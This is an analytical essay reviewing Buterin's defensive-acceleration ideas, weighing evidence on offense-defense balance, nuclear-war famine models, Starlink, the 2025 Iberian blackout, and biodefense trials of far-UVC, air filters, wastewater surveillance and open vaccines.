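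Most cases are harder to classify. Jervis pointed out that Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defenses to cover the battlefield, even though anti-aircraft weapons seem purely defensive because they have to wait for enemy planes to come to them. Defenses can make an attack possible by protecting the attacker from the response, and missile defense raises the same worry about nuclear war. In biodefense, a government that secretly vaccinated its soldiers against a rare pathogen would give its neighbors good reason for alarm, although the vaccine itself harms nobody.

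Cyberdefense has the same problem. Defense One (2017) discussed a report that the United States was planting code in sensitive Russian computer systems after Russia interfered in the 2016 election. The Americans could use the code to strike if Russia attacked again, and they wanted Russia to find it. Officials in Washington could see this visible threat of retaliation as defensive, but officials in Moscow who found foreign code in their systems very probably would not.

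Nielsen also argues that simple definitions can misclassify technologies. If a technology is offensive whenever its owner can use it to kill people in another country, then vaccines could count as weapons, because a country could let people die by withholding them. He finds it clearer to ask whose interest a technology serves, but admits that this is tricky too, because people who spread misinformation often sincerely believe they are helping.

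How easily others can recognize a technology as defensive thus varies at least as much within each domain as between domains. An air filter and a secret vaccination programme are both biodefense, but only the secret programme would start an arms race. Anyone choosing projects by Buterin's standards would learn more from asking how a nervous neighbor would see each project than from knowing its domain.

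### How the balance changes with investment

A field may favor attack at one level of investment and defense at another, although people often describe the balance as fixed. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe asked what happens when both sides put more into a conflict without inventing anything new. In their simple models of ground invasions and of attacks on software flaws, growing investment favors attackers at first and defenders later.

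In an invasion, a defender with few troops cannot guard the whole border, so an attacker can gather its forces at a gap. If both armies grow a little, the gap remains and the attacker has more soldiers to send through it. Once the defender has enough troops to cover the whole border, further growth on both sides makes the line harder to break.

Software works similarly, as a simplified model shows. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each have the same chance, *p*, of finding any one of them. The defender immediately repairs whatever she finds. The attacker can use a flaw only if he has found it and she has not, which has a probability of *p*(1 − *p*). When *p* is 10%, he can expect 9 usable flaws. At 50% he can expect 25, so better tools for both sides have left the program much less secure. At 90% the number falls back to 9, and at 99% it is about 1.

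An attacker may need only one flaw, however. If both sides find 99% of the flaws, the attacker still has about a 63% chance of finding at least one that the defender missed. That chance doesn't drop below 10% until both sides find 99.9%.

Buterin told 80,000 Hours that if everyone had an infinitely capable tool for finding bugs, every developer would run it before publishing code, and attackers using the same tool afterward would find nothing. That is a good argument about the far end of this curve, but it doesn't address the period before tools become that capable. It also assumes that defenders install their repairs. A hospital with an old scanner that nobody updates gets no benefit from an available repair, while its attackers still get the better tools.

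Garfinkel and Dafoe's result doesn't necessarily apply to pathogens, where Buterin expects both attack and defense to advance in sudden jumps. A slightly modified Covid virus is relatively easy to detect because wastewater detectors already look for its genetic sequence, but an attacker who can design an entirely new pathogen would evade them. Installing powerful air cleaning almost everywhere would be a jump for defense, and nanotechnology might then put attackers ahead again. So the label "defense-dominant" can be right for a domain this year and wrong a few years later, even if the domain's definition stays the same.

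### Whether a strong domain makes up for a weak one

The computer scientist Wei Dai worried that AI may speed up research in many fields at once. If even one of those fields turns out to favor attackers, it could destabilize the world or kill everyone, so people would need to be lucky in all of them. Wiblin put this worry to Buterin in the 80,000 Hours interview.

Buterin answered that one field favoring attackers is not a failure by itself, because "defence-dominant domains can compensate for offence-dominant domains". He said this had happened many times. For example, cannons made castles obsolete, but he thought it unclear whether physical warfare as a whole favors attackers more now than it did 1,000 years ago.

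One reader of the interview objected that strong cyberdefense does nothing about weak biodefense, or vice versa. The reader also thought that physical warfare obviously favors attackers today if nuclear weapons count. Buterin's cannon example doesn't support his argument much either. Engineers responded to cannons with low, thick earthen walls, which were a new defense against the same kind of attack, and better quarantine did not make cities safer from cannons.

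Buterin and his critic can both be right, depending on how an attack works. Suppose an attacker has three independent routes to catastrophe (hacking, a plague and mass persuasion), each with a 10% chance of success. The chance that all three fail is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 27.1%. If perfect cyberdefense closes the hacking route, that chance falls to 19%. That reduction is well worth having, but the chance of a successful plague is still 10%.

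The critic's case is even stronger when the routes have unequal chances. If the plague has a 30% chance and the other two have 1% each, the combined chance is about 31.4%. Perfect defenses against both hacking and persuasion would lower it only to 30%.

Now suppose that an attacker has to hack a DNA company's screening system and then turn what he orders into a working pathogen, and that each step independently has a 10% chance of success. He succeeds 1% of the time. A perfect defense against the hack would stop him completely, even if biodefense were hopeless, so here a strong domain does compensate for a weak one. Buterin relies on the same logic when he says that fixing cybersecurity would remove every scenario in which a superintelligent AI has to hack things. He is right about those scenarios, but Dai is also worried about the ones that don't require hacking.

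A step that looks necessary may also have a substitute. If the attacker can try bribing an employee as well as hacking the system, and the bribe has an independent 10% chance of working, he gets the DNA 19% of the time and completes the attack 1.9% of the time. Bribery, which is neither a pathogen nor a computer problem, has nearly doubled the risk.

Independence is the weakest assumption here, because an AI that is very good at hacking may well be very good at biology too. In the extreme case, where success at one step guarantees success at the other, the two-step attack works 10% of the time instead of 1%. For alternative routes, correlation lowers the chance of success from 27.1% toward 10%, since an attacker who succeeds by one route would have succeeded by all of them. Correlation therefore weakens the argument for compensation most, because that argument depends on attackers being good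 at one thing and bad at another.

Cyberdefense can also help biodefense by keeping it running. Suppose a network of air monitors and filters would stop 90% of outbreaks, but hackers have an independent 10% chance of disabling it during an outbreak. The network then stops only 81%. Perfect cyberdefense would raise that to 90%, but no higher, because the network fails to stop the other 10% even when it is working.

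Nielsen worries about routes that no domain can close, which he calls "recipes for ruin". These are technologies that could threaten civilization and would be trivial to make if people knew how. Nobody knows whether such recipes exist. If they do, he thinks d/acc is a good start but that the only sensible protection may be for nobody to discover them. Each recipe would be a separate route in the calculation, so stronger defenses elsewhere would not change its probability.

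The idea that strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another is least convincing in Buterin's political argument. He thinks people submit to a protector when they cannot protect themselves. People with secure phones but no defense against plagues would still need a protector, who could ask for power in return. A good average across the four domains wouldn't prevent this, because people need a protector if there is even one danger they can't handle on their own.

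## Physical resilience: evidence from wars, blackouts and famine models

The evidence on physical resilience comes from computer models of disasters that have never happened and from smaller, real disruptions, because nobody can cut off a country's food to test it.

If Buterin is right that broken supply chains would cause most of the deaths in a nuclear war, it makes sense to rank sturdy infrastructure above missile shields, because a shield that lets some missiles through does nothing for people who starve afterward. He is also wary of military technology in general, arguing that enthusiasm for it seems to require trusting whichever country leads in technology to be on the right side of most wars, including future ones. A grain store or a village battery doesn't require that much trust in its owner, since neither is much use for attacking anyone.

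### Hunger after a nuclear war

In 2022, a team of climate, crop and fishery modelers centered on Rutgers University estimated how many people would run out of food after a nuclear war. Burning cities can push soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that would wash it out. Sunlight heats the soot, which makes it rise further. The soot then spreads around the world and stays up for years, making the ground below darker, colder and drier. The team simulated six amounts of soot in a climate model, used the resulting weather to estimate harvests and fish catches, and added up the calories left in each country.

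| Modeled war | Soot, million tonnes | Killed by the explosions | Without food at the end of the second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 small weapons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, 250 larger weapons | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| United States and Russia, 4,400 weapons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In all six cases, hunger threatens at least nine times as many people as the explosions kill. If the soot estimates are roughly right, Buterin is correct that most of the victims would survive the blast and die later.

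The totals depend on severe assumptions. International food trade stops completely, people eat all the stored food in the first year, and farmers keep growing the same crops in the same places. In the version shown here, people eat half of the grain that now goes to livestock. Each country then gives 1,911 kilocalories a day to as many people as it can and nothing to everyone else. The team also ignored shortages of fuel and fertilizer, which makes the results too mild. The billions in the last column are people the remaining food could not support if hardly anyone adapted, so they shouldn't be read as a forecast.

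Members of the same group later studied the danger from extra ultraviolet light that gets through when soot damages the ozone layer. In *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation*, Xu, Xia and colleagues (2026) estimated that the smallest war in the table would cause up to 75,000 extra skin cancer deaths over a century. After the largest war, soot would block so much sunlight that skin cancer deaths would fall slightly. Both changes are tiny compared with the number of people at risk of famine.

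### Lost sunlight and lost trade

Buterin blames supply chains, but the 2022 estimates combine a supply-chain failure (no trade) with a failed harvest. *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine*, by Rivers, Hinge and colleagues, models the two separately for the worst case, 150 million tonnes of soot. It calculates the share of humanity that could get 2,100 kilocalories a day in the leanest month. Except for the figure for today's food system, the results below assume that people waste less, ration stored food, and feed themselves before feeding animals or making fuel from crops.

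| | Trade stops | Trade continues |
|---|---|---|
| Normal sunlight | 94% | 116% (today's food system) |
| Sunlight blocked by soot | 51% | 69% |
| Sunlight blocked, with emergency foods | 68% | 109% |

Losing trade alone leaves 6% of people without enough food, while losing sunlight alone leaves 31%. Most of the hunger in this scenario comes from darkness and cold, so "supply chain disruptions" is the wrong name for it. But trade matters much more once the harvest has failed. It feeds an additional 18% of the world if people rely on ordinary foods. With emergency foods, everyone can be fed if trade continues, but a third of humanity goes hungry if it stops.

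These figures are best cases. Rivers and colleagues left out continued fighting, hoarding, economic collapse and the loss of trade in seeds and fertilizer.

Lost sunlight would also destroy much of the food trade. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski et al., 2025) uses a simple network model in which a country that loses 30% of its harvest exports 30% less. In the model, if 37 million tonnes of soot blocked sunlight, most countries would lose between half and all of their food imports, because the cold would hit the main exporters hardest. If a worldwide infrastructure failure reduced wheat harvests by a similar amount, most countries would lose a quarter to a half of their imports, because the damage would be spread more evenly. Neither result includes export bans, which governments often impose when food is short.

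The best support for Buterin's wording comes from a study of worldwide power failure, a disaster that need not involve soot. Nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere can wreck power grids with an electromagnetic pulse, and replacing a large transformer takes 12 to 24 months. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) estimates how crop yields would change if grids failed worldwide and farmers lost industrial supplies. It bases the estimates on present-day yields in places that use different amounts of fertilizer, pesticide, irrigation and machinery. Harvests of the four main crops would fall by 15% to 37% in the first year, while farmers ration their stocks of supplies, and by 35% to 48% once those run out. Parts of Europe and the Americas could lose up to 75%, while most African countries would lose much less because their farmers use fewer industrial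 supplies.

### The dispute over soot

The famine estimates depend on estimates of soot, which scientists dispute. In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, Ross (2025) found that their views largely divide by employer. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies generally expect severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, such as Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, generally doubt it. Both groups accept that a large amount of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the planet, but they disagree about how much would get there.

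Ross points out that the weapons laboratories benefit from an aggressive nuclear policy, but he doesn't think the university scientists are politically neutral either. Their motives aren't evidence of how well a modern city burns. Outsiders have had trouble checking the Los Alamos calculations because the code and data are hard to obtain, and the famine studies come from a few researchers who often reuse the same climate simulations.

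The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress requested, did not choose between the two sides. The committee did no modeling of its own. It found the greatest uncertainty in how cities burn and how people respond. It thought countries were more likely to use about half of their weapons than all of them, and its largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, compared with 4,400 in the worst famine estimate. It mainly recommended running several models on the same scenarios and comparing the results, as climate scientists already do for global warming.

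If the critics are right about soot, Buterin's claim depends mainly on famine caused by wrecked grids, ports and factories. Work by Moersdorf and colleagues makes such a famine plausible, but they estimated lost harvests, not deaths, and assumed that the whole world loses its infrastructure at once.

### Emergency foods

The world stores enough food for about six months. *Resilient foods for preventing global famine* (García Martínez, Behr and colleagues, 2025) therefore sets three requirements for a "resilient food". It must be able to feed a large share of humanity, people must be able to keep producing it during the disaster, and production must grow before the stores run out. Candidates include seaweed, cold-tolerant crops planted nearer the equator, sugar made from wood in converted paper mills, and bacteria that turn natural gas into protein.

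The last requirement is the hardest to meet. According to *Methane Single Cell Protein*, protein from natural gas would sell in shops for an affordable $3 to $5 per dry kilogram, but the industry would need 2.5 to 4.5 years to meet the world's protein needs. It could help later in a famine, but other foods would have to fill the gap first. The best result in the table above also assumes that people quickly build 190 million hectares of simple greenhouses, an area almost as large as Mexico.

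Preparing would be cheap by comparison. Rivers and colleagues assume that technical preparation and planning would cost $30 million to $300 million, or less than four cents per person alive. That excludes the cost of building the factories and greenhouses after the disaster.

The quickest source of extra food is the crops people already grow but don't eat. García Martínez and colleagues report that the maize Americans turned into fuel in 2022 contained enough calories for about 600 million people. American law requires fuel companies to use a set amount of biofuel even after a bad harvest. Suspending that requirement in an emergency would in effect create a grain reserve without new warehouses.

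Models can't settle some practical questions. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply*, a study of New Zealand, excludes potatoes because frost damages their leaves, while a similar American study includes them. Nobody has calibrated the crop models for the dim light of a nuclear winter, although researchers have begun trials in growth chambers. Much of the work on resilient foods comes from the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, a nonprofit that promotes them, so successful trials by other groups would be especially valuable.

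### Starlink in Ukraine

About an hour before Russian troops crossed the border in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled thousands of modems on a satellite network run by the American company Viasat. Two days later, a Ukrainian minister publicly asked Elon Musk for help. Within hours, Musk turned on Starlink, the satellite internet service owned by his company SpaceX, and the first terminals arrived two days later. A terminal is a small dish that connects to satellites overhead, so it can work from a battery or generator after shelling has cut the local cables.

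Hospitals, engineers repairing the power grid and army units all used Starlink. When Ukraine recovered the city of Kherson in November 2022, residents without electricity or phone service gathered around terminals to contact their families. This is good evidence that Starlink can restore communication where ground networks have failed, but weaker evidence that it kept the whole country online. Most Ukrainians still used cables and mobile networks, which crews kept repairing under fire.

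Relying on Starlink also made Ukraine dependent on Elon Musk's decisions. In September 2022, he refused to extend coverage to Crimea for a Ukrainian drone attack on the Russian fleet. Reuters reported in 2025 that he had also ordered a cut in coverage during a Ukrainian counteroffensive that autumn, which SpaceX disputed. In July 2025, a software failure took the whole network down for about two and a half hours, including along the front line. Starlink can lose a few of its thousands of satellites with little effect, but they all depend on the same company and control software.

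### The blackout in Spain and Portugal

On April 28, 2025, just after 12:30 p.m. in Spain, mainland Spain and Portugal lost almost all their electricity within seconds. The voltage on the Spanish grid had risen too high. Power plants disconnected to protect their equipment, which raised the voltage elsewhere and made more plants disconnect. Operators restored most of the supply by the next morning.

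Solar power was producing more than half of Spain's electricity when the grid failed, yet many houses with rooftop panels lost power too. Most rooftop systems synchronize with the grid and switch off when it fails, partly to avoid electrocuting repair workers. A house could keep its lights on only if it had equipment to disconnect from the grid and run independently, usually with a battery. Hospitals relied on diesel generators. Mobile phone masts worked until their backup batteries ran out, in many places after a few hours. Three members of a family in Galicia died, apparently of carbon monoxide poisoning from a home generator.

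Operators restarted the grid with electricity from France and Morocco and from local hydroelectric plants that can start without outside power.

In his 2025 essay, Buterin calls solar power and batteries "amazing for decentralization and physical resilience". The blackout supports this claim for batteries, provided that people also install the right switches. Panels alone did little for their owners. The blackout lasted less than a day, so it is weak evidence of how the same equipment would cope with weeks without a grid. In the worst nuclear winter, sunlight over farmland would fall by about 85%, so a village that depended on solar panels would lose most of its power when it needed heat.

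### Settlements on other planets

Buterin argues for settling other planets because a few self-sufficient people elsewhere could survive something terrible on Earth. His own account of the dangers weakens this argument. He writes that many "islands of civilization" on Earth would remain to pick up the pieces even after a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. He thinks a hostile superintelligent AI, by contrast, could kill everyone, and that even Mars may not be safe from it.

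His other argument is that learning to live on Mars would teach people to live self-sufficiently on Earth, but people can work on that without leaving. In 1991, eight people sealed themselves inside Biosphere 2, a glass complex in Arizona that cost roughly $150 million, and tried to live for two years on what grew there. Oxygen fell from 21% of the air to about 14%, and the managers had to pump in more. Nobody has built a self-sufficient settlement in space, so there is no reliable cost estimate for one. Even the crew of the International Space Station, only about 400 kilometers up, receives food and spare parts from Earth. For the price of Biosphere 2, governments could pay for a good part of the preparation for emergency foods, which would help far more people.

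### Who benefits, and who is in charge

Most of these tools, such as seaweed farms and household batteries, favor defenders because they are of little use in an attack. Starlink, Buterin's own example, is the clear exception. Ukrainian forces have steered attack drones with it, and Russian units have obtained terminals through middlemen. Food reserves could also weaken a deterrent to nuclear attack. Ross explains that some scientists argue soot would make even a successful first strike suicidal for the attacker. A government confident of feeding its own people would have less reason to fear that.

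Fewer of the tools work without central coordination. Batteries and vegetable gardens do, but the largest gains in the famine models come from measures that usually need a government. Rivers and colleagues found that, without trade, cutting waste, rationing, and prioritizing food for people over animal feed and fuel raise the share of needs met from 15% to 51%. Adding every resilient food raises it by only another 17 percentage points. Somebody has to enforce the rationing, and governments have to agree to keep selling food abroad while their own citizens are frightened.

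Living without long supply chains, as Buterin prefers, therefore works better in a blackout than in a famine. A village with its own food and power needs a protector less, as he hopes. But people in large cities cannot grow enough food to live on, and in a long famine they would depend on whoever controlled the grain.

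## Biodefense: evidence from laboratory and building trials

People catch airborne infections every winter, so researchers can test biodefense more directly than plans for surviving a nuclear war. They can put air filters in some buildings and not in others, then compare how many people fall ill. So far, the results from real buildings have been much weaker than those from laboratories.

Buterin plans a series of defenses for when a pathogen is spreading because safeguards such as DNA order screening and limits on dangerous research have failed. Clean indoor air slows the spread of every airborne disease, including ones nobody has identified yet. Sewage monitoring and automated searches of public reports detect an outbreak early, and people use cheap tests to find out whether they are infected. Local manufacturers then make a vaccine from a published design.

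Buterin's model is the 19th-century engineers who defeated cholera by cleaning up the water supply. Clean tap water protects people who never think about cholera, and he wants clean air to work the same way, so that nobody needs "the sledgehammer of social compulsion". He thinks badly designed mandates may even make an epidemic worse. But cities built their waterworks with taxes and building rules, and clean air would probably need some of both, though a ventilation rule for landlords is far less intrusive than an order to stay at home.

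Balvi, Buterin's grant-maker, has funded open-source work on most of the chain. Buterin argues that secrecy about vaccines damages public trust and lets companies avoid scrutiny. Open designs also allow a factory in another country to make the same product without asking permission. But a company whose rivals can copy its vaccine will struggle to recover the cost of large trials. Buterin accepts that some of these projects will need continuing support from donors.

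### How clean air lowers the risk

Engineers usually estimate airborne infection with the Wells-Riley formula, which dates from a study of a measles outbreak, according to *Preventing Airborne Disease Transmission*:

P = 1 − exp(−Iqpt/Q)

*P* is the probability that a susceptible person in the room becomes infected. *I* is the number of infectious people present, and *q* is the number of infectious doses each breathes out per hour. *p* is the volume of air a susceptible person breathes per hour, *t* is the number of hours spent in the room, and *Q* is the volume of clean air supplied per hour. Exp raises *e*, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets.

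A "dose" here is the amount that would infect 63% of susceptible people, as *COVID-19 Contagion Risk Estimation Model for Indoor Environments* explains. The figure is below 100% because infection depends partly on chance.

Suppose one infected person exhales 25 doses an hour and a visitor inhales 0.5 cubic meters of air an hour for two hours. With 100 cubic meters of clean air an hour, the visitor inhales an average of 0.25 doses (25 × 0.5 × 2 ÷ 100) and has about a 22% chance of infection. With 400 cubic meters, the average falls to 0.0625 doses and the chance of infection to about 6%.

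The clean air can come from a window, a filter or an ultraviolet lamp, since air containing dead viruses is as safe as air without any. *Direct estimates of absolute ventilation and estimated Mycobacterium tuberculosis transmission risk* points out that the formula assumes the air in the room is well mixed, so it cannot show how much higher the risk is next to an infected person than across the room.

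### Far-UVC light in test rooms

Conventional germicidal lamps emit 254-nanometer ultraviolet light, which can burn skin and eyes, so installers aim them above people's heads or enclose them. Far-UVC lamps use a shorter wavelength, usually 222 nanometers, which barely penetrates living skin but passes easily through something as small as a virus. The review *Managing infectious aerosols to counter engineered pandemics* explains that these lamps can light the occupied part of a room as well as the space above it. They might therefore disinfect the air between two people talking, which a filter in the corner would clean too late.

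The best controlled test took place in a sealed chamber about the size of a bedroom. Eadie, Hiwar and colleagues describe it in *Far-UVC (222 nm) efficiently inactivates an airborne pathogen in a room-sized chamber* (2022). They released a common bacterium continuously while ventilation replaced the air three times an hour, then switched on five ceiling lamps. At an intensity based on international exposure guidelines, live bacteria in the air fell by 92% in under 15 minutes. At a higher intensity that American guidelines allow, they fell by 98.4% in under five minutes.

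Ventilation alone would need about 38 air changes an hour (3 ÷ 0.08) to get the same 92% reduction, so the lamps were equivalent to about 35 extra air changes an hour. Eadie and colleagues calculated that a portable filter would add only 6 to 16 in the same room. They also expect far-UVC to work better on influenza and coronaviruses, which in smaller laboratory tests were easier to inactivate than the bacterium.

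Buonanno, Kleiman and colleagues (2024), in *222 nm far-UVC light markedly reduces the level of infectious airborne virus*, tested the lamps in a real workplace, a room at Columbia University where staff clean mouse cages. The dirty bedding fills the air with a mouse virus that is harmless to people. The lamps were on in some weeks and off in others, and the air held 99.8% less infectious virus when they were on. The result comes from only 20 measurements in a room with poor air mixing. The reduction was also far larger than the light's measured intensity should have caused, based on the team's benchtop tests, and they could not fully explain why.

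Ultraviolet light can also start chemical reactions that make indoor air worse. In *Effects of germicidal far-UVC on ozone and particulate matter*, Hosseini Narouei, Tang and colleagues (2025) investigated this problem in a small conference room. Buonanno and colleagues detected no extra ozone, but the air in their room was replaced 36 times an hour, so they would not have expected any.

### Infections in animals

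Killing germs in the air also prevents infections in animals. In an older experiment that Eadie and colleagues describe, 35% of guinea pigs exposed to tuberculosis patients became infected, compared with 9.5% when conventional ultraviolet lamps disinfected the upper part of the room.

Experiments with hamsters and the Covid virus had even clearer results. *UV-C light completely blocks highly contagious Delta SARS-CoV-2 aerosol transmission in hamsters* (Fischer, Port and colleagues, 2022) reported that ultraviolet treatment stopped all airborne transmission between the animals. *UV-C Light Intervention as a Barrier against Airborne Transmission of SARS-CoV-2* (Ragan, Perez and colleagues, 2024) reported the same result with a commercial device. Both teams included employees of companies with a stake in the technology, though the two teams were separate.

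These experiments were about air alone. People who share a building also shake hands, eat at the same table and talk face to face.

### Trials in care homes

The largest trial of filters in care homes found no clear benefit. In *High-Efficiency Particulate Air Filters to Prevent Winter Respiratory Infections in Care Homes*, Hay, Brierley and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 91 English homes to receive portable filters or carry on as usual. The homes with filters put up to five in shared rooms and one in each of up to 16 bedrooms. Staff recorded the symptoms of 1,158 residents every day.

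Residents with filters averaged 0.99 respiratory infections per winter, compared with 1.04 for those without. After adjusting for differences between the homes, the researchers estimated that the infection rate with filters was 0.92 times the rate without them. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values compatible with the data, ran from 0.64 to 1.33, so the filters might have prevented a third of infections or none. Hay and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of infections and acknowledge that it could have missed a worthwhile reduction of 25%.

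Poor use of the filters is an unlikely explanation, since staff reported that the typical bedroom filter was on 97% of the time. But the bedroom filters ran on their quietest setting and supplied only 60 cubic meters of clean air an hour, and nobody measured how clean the air became. Stronger filters would have been louder and draftier, and the researchers doubted that residents would accept them.

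Conventional ultraviolet lamps did about as well in Australia. *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care* (Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues, 2025) tested them in the corridors, lobbies and dining rooms of four care homes. Each home had two zones, and the lamps were on in one zone at a time, switching about every eight weeks. Over two years there were 227 infections with the lamps on and 248 with them off. The infection rate with the lamps was 0.91 times the rate without them, with a range of 0.77 to 1.09.

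The researchers then compared how quickly infections accumulated over the whole period and found 12.2% fewer per week with the lamps on, a statistically significant difference. *How ultraviolet light could reduce respiratory infection in aged care* (Shoubridge and Rogers, 2026) emphasizes this second result. It deserves less weight than the first because the team added the analysis after the pandemic forced them to extend the trial. Michael Klompas, a medical researcher at Harvard whom Facilities Dive quoted, thought the evidence so far showed "a limited impact on preventing infections".

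In his response to *AI 2027*, Buterin guessed that better indoor air might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4. If infections fell that much, they would occur at 0.25 times the normal rate, far below the most favorable values compatible with these two trials (0.64 and 0.77). His guess could still be right for much stronger equipment used in every building, but nobody has tested that.

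The only completed care-home trial of far-UVC found a very large benefit that is hard to believe. *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* (Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues, 2026) compared ten Danish homes without lamps with one that had them in its common rooms and one that also had them in residents' bedrooms. Infections needing hospital treatment were 88% lower in the home with lamps only in common rooms, but just 31% lower in the home with more lamps, where the data were also compatible with no benefit.

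More lamps should not produce a smaller benefit. The researchers did not assign the homes at random, and the home with the best result cleaned its common rooms every day, while most of the others cleaned theirs less often. The infection total also included urinary infections, which often come from a person's own bacteria. One of the researchers worked for the company that made the lamps. Kristensen and colleagues call the findings preliminary and want a randomized trial.

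Such a trial is under way in Nova Scotia. *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)* (Nix, Meeker and colleagues, 2024) describes the plan to test far-UVC in care homes there. *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices* (Cornille, Luneau and colleagues, 2026) describes another randomized trial of ultraviolet devices, in French nursing homes.

### Trials in classrooms

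In 1942, researchers reported that measles and mumps spread less in classrooms with ultraviolet lamps near the ceiling. Modern trials of air filters have had less consistent results.

Sun, Haghnazari and colleagues (2025), in *Air Purifier Intervention for Respiratory Viral Exposure in Elementary Schools*, analyzed air from 200 American classrooms, each with four purifiers. In some rooms the purifiers made the same noise but had no filter, so teachers and pupils couldn't tell which kind they had. The real filters removed about one type of virus per classroom, from a typical total of three. They did not significantly reduce the chance of a high overall level of virus, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out either a large benefit or a large harm.

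A smaller Swiss study, *Air Cleaners and Respiratory Infections in Schools*, followed 38 pupils for seven weeks. Filters cut airborne particles by 77%. Pupils had 13 absences for respiratory infections with the filters and 22 without. The estimated risk of infection fell by 27%, but with so few pupils the true effect could easily have been zero.

Larger trials have measured attendance. Julin, Elgersma and colleagues (2026) report in *Air purifiers in classrooms for infection control* that absences fell by 12.5% in an Italian trial in 95 classrooms, but the result was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. *The Efficacy of Portable Air Filters in Classrooms on Indoor Air Quality* (2026) reports no measurable overall benefit for attendance or schoolwork in a Nebraska trial.

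The results may be mixed partly because some filters add little to the ventilation a room already has. In their own pilot study in Norway, Julin and colleagues found that portable purifiers reduced fine particles by only 29% in mechanically ventilated classrooms, which is too small a reduction to expect a large effect on illness.

### Why much cleaner air may prevent little illness

Even very effective air cleaning can reduce illness only modestly, because the risk of infection does not fall in proportion to the number of germs. The table applies the Wells-Riley formula to the earlier example, to ten such visits by the same person, and to a single visit with someone who breathes out 20 times as many doses.

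| Situation | Risk with 100 cubic meters of clean air an hour | Risk with 400 |
|---|---|---|
| One two-hour visit | 22% | 6% |
| Ten two-hour visits | 92% | 46% |
| One visit, 20 times as many doses | 99% | 71% |

Airborne germs are reduced by 75% in every row. The risk from a single ordinary visit falls by almost three-quarters, but the risk over ten visits falls by only half. The risk from someone extremely infectious falls by little more than a quarter, because enough germs remain to infect most people. Care home residents are closer to the second row, since they spend all winter in the same building.

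Air cleaning also works only on infections that spread through the air of the treated rooms. If 30% of infections spread that way, removing 90% of the germs from the air could prevent at most about 27% of infections. Hay and colleagues suggest that touch and close conversation may account for most infections in care homes. Far-UVC might reduce spread during conversation, but neither lamps nor filters will do much to prevent spread by touch.

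The way researchers count infections may also hide some of the benefit. Hay and colleagues counted symptoms such as a runny nose or a cough, which can have other causes. When they counted only infections that came with a physical or mental decline, the rate with filters was 0.67 times the rate without them. That is more encouraging, but the range of 0.41 to 1.10 includes 1, which would mean no effect.

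Small reductions in transmission can still matter in an epidemic. If each infected person infects 1.05 others on average, the outbreak grows. A 9% reduction lowers that figure to 0.96, and the outbreak shrinks. The same reduction would do little against a virus that each infected person passes to three others.

### Finding an outbreak early

Wastewater surveillance has a better record in the field. In 2013, routine sewage tests in Israel found poliovirus. Health workers gave nearly a million children an extra vaccine in a national campaign, and the outbreak ended without paralyzing anyone. This is close to what Buterin wants from early detection, although success also depended on the campaign and a vaccine that already existed.

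The advantage for Covid was smaller. In New Haven in the spring of 2020, Yale researchers found that virus levels in sewage rose one to four days before hospital admissions. The sewage levels were six to eight days ahead of published test results, but at most two days ahead when the researchers dated each test by when the patient took it. Most of that lead therefore came from the delay between taking tests and publishing the results. Researchers in San Diego later detected new variants in sewage up to 14 days before they appeared in patients' samples.

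Sewage monitoring fits Buterin's second test well because one sample can cover a whole city without identifying anybody. Sampling a single building is less anonymous. In August 2020, the University of Arizona found the coronavirus in one dormitory's sewage, tested all 311 people there and found two who were infected without symptoms. The university may have prevented an outbreak, but an authority with worse intentions could use the same method to search for drug users.

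Tests for known sequences would miss an entirely new pathogen, so laboratories can look for one by sequencing all the genetic material in a sample. But a virus that has infected few people will make up a tiny share of that material, and some respiratory viruses leave little trace in sewage.

Some evidence suggests that faster tests for individuals help too. CIDRAP's *Point-of-care respiratory virus testing in nursing homes could prevent hospital transfers* describes a randomized trial in 20 Toronto homes during the 2024–25 season, in which some homes received machines to run genetic tests on site. As the headline suggests, the benefit may be that residents are treated sooner where they live.

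### Open vaccines

The history of Covid vaccines shows that the design part of Buterin's one-month goal is realistic. Moderna chose the design of its vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. Testing and manufacturing then took most of a year. The first volunteer received the vaccine in March, and American regulators authorized it in December. Publishing the design would not have shortened the wait to see whether vaccinated people caught Covid less often.

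Balvi has supported two different vaccine projects. RaDVaC, a group of volunteer scientists, published instructions in 2020 for a nasal vaccine simple enough to mix in a small laboratory, and its members took it themselves. They showed that people could share a vaccine design quickly, but no controlled trial has shown that the vaccine prevents illness. PopVax, a company in Hyderabad, develops mRNA vaccines, and in 2024 an American government institute agreed to run the first human trial of its Covid vaccine. A first trial can measure safety and antibody levels but is too small to show how well a vaccine protects people.

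Corbevax is the strongest example of an open vaccine. Scientists at Texas Children's Hospital and Baylor College of Medicine developed it without patenting it, and the Indian company Biological E manufactured it. Indian regulators authorized it in December 2021, relying mainly on a comparison of antibody levels with those from an existing vaccine, not on a trial that counted infections. Tens of millions of children received it, which shows that an unpatented vaccine can reach many people. But it took almost two years and a large factory, so it doesn't show that a hospital could make its own vaccine within weeks.

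### The 2042 outbreak

In Buterin's story about 2042, instructions for making a vaccine should be ready within weeks, but the outbreak ends because air filtering is already widespread and 60% of people follow a simple routine. They put on a mask if their pocket air tester detects the virus, and stay home if they test positive.

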